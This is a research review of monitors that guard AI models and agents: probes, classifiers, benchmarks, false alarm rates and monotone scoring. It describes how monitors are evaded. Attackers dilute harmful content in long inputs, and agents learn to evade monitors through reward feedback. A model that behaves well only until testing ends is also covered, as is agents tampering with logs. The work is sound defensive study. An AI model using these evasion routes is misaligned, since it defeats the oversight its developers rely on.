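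As the guarded model writes, the probe keeps a running score. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

*z* = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

Anthropic tested each version by asking red-teamers, people hired or rewarded for attacking a system, to try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

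| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Refusals in real traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Reply judged in context | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

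The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the version that judged every reply in context with a large classifier, a saving that is easy to believe. The refusal rate fell by less than the headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems combined provide better evidence of a gain, with eight high-risk vulnerabilities in roughly 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the rewards for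 red-teamers changed between tests, so the new designs may not explain the whole difference.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had not gone into the training data. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, almost matching the larger classifier. Combining the two worked substantially better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. In malware detection too, a second model helps only insofar as it makes different mistakes from the first.

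An attacker who fools the fast first stage never reaches the stronger one, as in the layered malware detector that Ponte and colleagues built. The probe clears more than 94% of traffic on its own, so the system's safety depends heavily on how rarely the probe clears an attack.

### Long inputs and diluted evidence

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short attack requests, ordinary traffic, harmless questions about security and conversations of several turns. It included no long inputs, although people can send the deployed model an entire code base. Training on long inputs raised the cost 22-fold because the recorded activity did not fit in the chips' memory.

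A probe gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) and has to pool these scores into one. The simplest method takes the average,

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>,

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the score of token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token input. It then contributes less than 0.06% of the average, and harmless code determines the verdict. This is the dilution that lets attackers evade malware detectors by adding harmless content. Kramár and colleagues also use the word "dilution", and their remedy resembles that of MalSets. They take the highest value instead of the average.

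| How the probe pools its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average within any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token values, on 20 scales | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

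The pooling method had little effect on how well probes detected short, undisguised attacks, but it accounted for almost all the difference between probes on long ones. A probe that takes the highest average within a short window did nearly as well as one trained on long inputs, without the extra computation that such training requires. Kramár and colleagues ran an automated search through about 2,500 probe designs, and both of the designs they selected used something like a maximum.

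Taking the maximum over single tokens is risky, as the last row shows, because an input of 900,000 tokens is likely to contain at least one that scores high by accident. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes most of these accidental high scores. Anthropic smooths its probe's scores over 16 tokens in training for the same reason.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.6% on the test data, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe first and sending Gemini only the 8% of cases where the probe's result was inconclusive gave a lower error than either had alone, although the uncertainty in these error estimates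 was too large to be confident of the ranking.

The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. These probes handle long inputs better than disguised ones. The selected probe missed 42% of attack requests that another language model had rewritten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Dilution also affects monitors that follow an agent from step to step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, track how each new message or tool result changes the agent's internal state *h*. Their monitor, DART, measures each change along a direction *u* associated with unsafe behaviour and adds up the results:

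*A*<sub>t</sub> = Σ (*h*<sub>i+1</sub> − *h*<sub>i</sub>) · *u*.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score *A*<sub>t</sub> passes a threshold. With a simple choice of *u*, harmless steps also moved the score, and over a long job their contributions obscured those of the few harmful ones. In a test where about a quarter of the steps carried signs of an attack, this version caught between 7% and 40% of attacks, depending on which of six models it watched. Wang and colleagues then adjusted *u* so that an average harmless step adds nothing, and removed the main directions in which harmless steps vary. The corrected monitor caught 60% to 85%.

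The correction happened when the monitor was built, so it added no work during use. But it offers no guarantee, because individual harmless steps can still lower the score.

### Held-out attacks and adaptive tests

Malware research suggests testing a detector on whole types of attack left out of its training, and the evidence on monitors supports this. The Gemini probe that averaged its scores would have looked acceptable in a test limited to short, undisguised attacks. In AutoMonitor-Bench, the monitor trained on unsafe code caught almost all unsafe code, but that result poorly predicted its performance on gaming.

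A monitor can be too specialised even if nobody has trained it on attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) collects about 6,200 records of agents at work. The records cover users who split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and outsiders who plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Its monitors were mostly ordinary language models given different instructions.

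One monitor read the whole record and judged whether the tasks were harmful in combination. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.96 for split requests but 0.52 for planted instructions. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the agent's latest action instead, the figures were 0.95 and 0.99. Changing the question fixed the monitor without new training data, which isn't possible with a detector such as Drebin.

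Testing on unfamiliar red-teamers, as Anthropic did, is less informative than holding out whole kinds of attack, because two people can discover the same kind independently.

There is less evidence on adaptive testing, because most published tests of monitors use fixed collections of examples. Pramod and colleagues say that a good score on their benchmark shows nothing about robustness to an intentional adversary. Anthropic's red-teaming was closer to adaptive testing, because people could keep trying new approaches against a working system. Adaptive attackers have defeated published monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of testing with access to OpenAI's code uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

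Outsiders rarely get that kind of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

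METR calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A review of documents can find gaps in an argument, but it cannot replace trying to get past the monitor.

Adaptive tests may be less urgent for agents that act on their own than for human attackers. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The agents that recently broke into other companies' systems left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Miss rates from fixed collections are therefore a reasonable guide, for now, to how a monitor will do against an agent that misbehaves without outside help, but a poor guide to how it will do against people.

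### False alarm rates

The results from AutoMonitor-Bench show that the false alarm rate should be fixed before comparing monitors, just as it should be for malware detectors. These rates vary widely between studies. Cunningham and colleagues set their final thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Pramod and colleagues allowed 10%, and several monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench flagged more than a third of harmless work.

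A 10% false alarm rate is too high for most uses. If one job in 1,000 involved misuse, a monitor that caught 94% of it at that rate would raise more than 100 false alarms for each real one. Even Anthropic's 0.05% rate means 500 refusals per million exchanges, and if only ten of those exchanges were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake denies one user an answer, but the burden would be much greater if a person had to investigate each alarm.

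A threshold does not always produce the intended rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues set thresholds that 10% of harmless sample records would exceed. On new records from one benchmark, the actual rate ranged from 0% to 28%, depending on the model. Pramod and colleagues also tested timing, giving a monitor credit only if its first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. Choosing the threshold on separate data, as a company would have to do, lowered one monitor's average score for split requests by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

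The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. The Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless conversations about it. Pramod and colleagues built records of agents refusing harmful requests. On most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals. A company that serves security professionals, or whose agents often refuse requests, would have many more false alarms than a test on average traffic predicts.

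An early alarm can be a mistake too. For split requests, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action caught 94% of the harmful records, but its first alarm fell within the right period in at most 43%. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless by themselves. The company would have to decide whether to stop an agent that had not yet done anything wrong.

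### Feedback and retraining

There is good evidence for limiting feedback during training, but almost none for limiting it during deployment. Wong and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to evade a monitor when the monitor's verdict affects its reward. None of the studies of monitors in this section varied how much an attacker could learn from the system during deployment. Results from malware suggest that limiting this would help only modestly, since the AI agents in *BypassGym* did nearly as well with little feedback as with a lot.

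Attackers may also be able to infer information that is only partly hidden. In an experiment in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a language model with an adversarial goal received only noisy hints about whether a safety assessment had ended, but still inferred this well enough to adjust its timing.

It is hard for a monitor to prevent harm without giving feedback, because anyone whose action it blocks learns the verdict. A monitor that reports to a human reviewer afterwards reveals less, but the response may come too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action as separate safeguards. In one incident that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for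 another two and a half hours. Rein also argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system, because a record is of little use if the agent can tamper with it.

There is partial evidence that retraining helps monitors withstand attack. Anthropic's newer classifiers had fewer known vulnerabilities than the 2025 design, but they also received more context, used a newer underlying model, and were combined with a probe, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from new training data. Cunningham and colleagues mention automated red-teaming as one way to improve those data in future. No experiment described here put a monitor through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, as Jurečková and colleagues did with malware detectors, so it remains unknown whether attackers would run out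 of options or keep finding new ones.

Monitors also need regular retraining because a probe reads the internal activity of one particular model. When the company replaces that model, it has to train a new probe, and results for the old one may not carry over. In AutoMonitor-Bench, training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour sometimes made it worse at catching another. Each update therefore needs testing on every category of misbehaviour, including those the new data were not meant to improve.

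Even a good test before release gives no assurance about an adversary who behaves well until the test is over. Singh proves a lower bound on the damage. Suppose that passing the test allows a system to do *H* further jobs without inspection, and that an adversary can then raise the rate of violations from *p* to *v*. If the test passes uncompromised systems with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the expected number of extra violations can reach at least

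*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

With 1,000 jobs, rates of 1% and 10%, and *γ* = 0.05, that is about 86 extra violations. A stricter test helps only if it also fails more uncompromised systems. Monitoring that continues after release avoids the problem because it can withdraw permission later. In Singh's experiment, it reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule. The system also completed fewer tasks, because some came after it had lost permission.

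### Would monotone scoring suit trajectories?

A monotone detector's score never falls when content is added, so a monitor with this property would rule out dilution in an agent's trajectory. None of the studies above set out to test such a monitor, so the arguments for and against it here are inferences.

Some of these systems already have part of the property. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply as soon as the score passes the threshold, so later text cannot reverse the verdict. This makes sense for harm that cannot be undone. Sending confidential files to a stranger is just as serious if the agent also does an hour of good work.

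Taking the highest score is not enough for a proof, however, because the proof for MalSets also requires the detector to score each item independently of the others. A language model judges a step based on everything before it, so earlier text can lower the score of a later action. To get the guarantee, a monitor would have to judge each action in isolation.

The simplest monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested works almost this way. It reads only the agent's current message and flags the record if any message scores above the threshold. At a false alarm rate of at most 10%, it caught 78% of the attacks that used split requests and 82% of those that used planted instructions. When the same model could also read the earlier messages, it caught 94% and 99.7%, respectively. The difference of 16 to 18 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much monotone scoring would lower the detection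 rate, and it is comparable to the 13 points that Incer and colleagues measured for malware. Monotone scoring would protect only against added messages, so an attacker could still change what the agent writes in the message that would otherwise be flagged.

Long jobs would make false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a harmless job of 200 steps has an 18% chance of causing an alarm. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the monitor could flag only about five harmless steps in a million. The Gemini probe that used a simple maximum had this problem, flagging 82% of long harmless inputs.

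The deepest difficulty is still permission, which a monotone monitor has to handle separately from the actions it scores. It could store permissions outside the trajectory, in a list *P* that the agent cannot edit. The score for a set of actions *S* would be

*f*(*S*, *P*) = max over *s* in *S*: *m*(*s*, *P*),

where *m*(*s*, *P*) is the mark for action *s*, and is 0 if *P* allows it. For a fixed *P*, further actions could never lower the score. It could fall only if someone with authority extended the list. Text in the trajectory that merely claims permission would have no effect, which would also protect the monitor against some planted instructions.

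This works best where a company can write down in advance what a job requires. Much real permission is informal, as when a user tells the agent to go ahead. Some system would then have to decide whether the message came from the user and what it permitted, and an attacker could try to fool that system instead. Scoring only the actions the agent carries out, and not its plans or messages, should at least avoid false alarms when an agent considers a harmful request and refuses it.

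Microsoft Defender runs monotone and ordinary models side by side, and this arrangement may suit AI agents better than a purely monotone monitor. A company could apply a monotone rule to the few irreversible actions, such as sending data outside the company or deleting backups, and use a monitor that reads the whole context for the rest.
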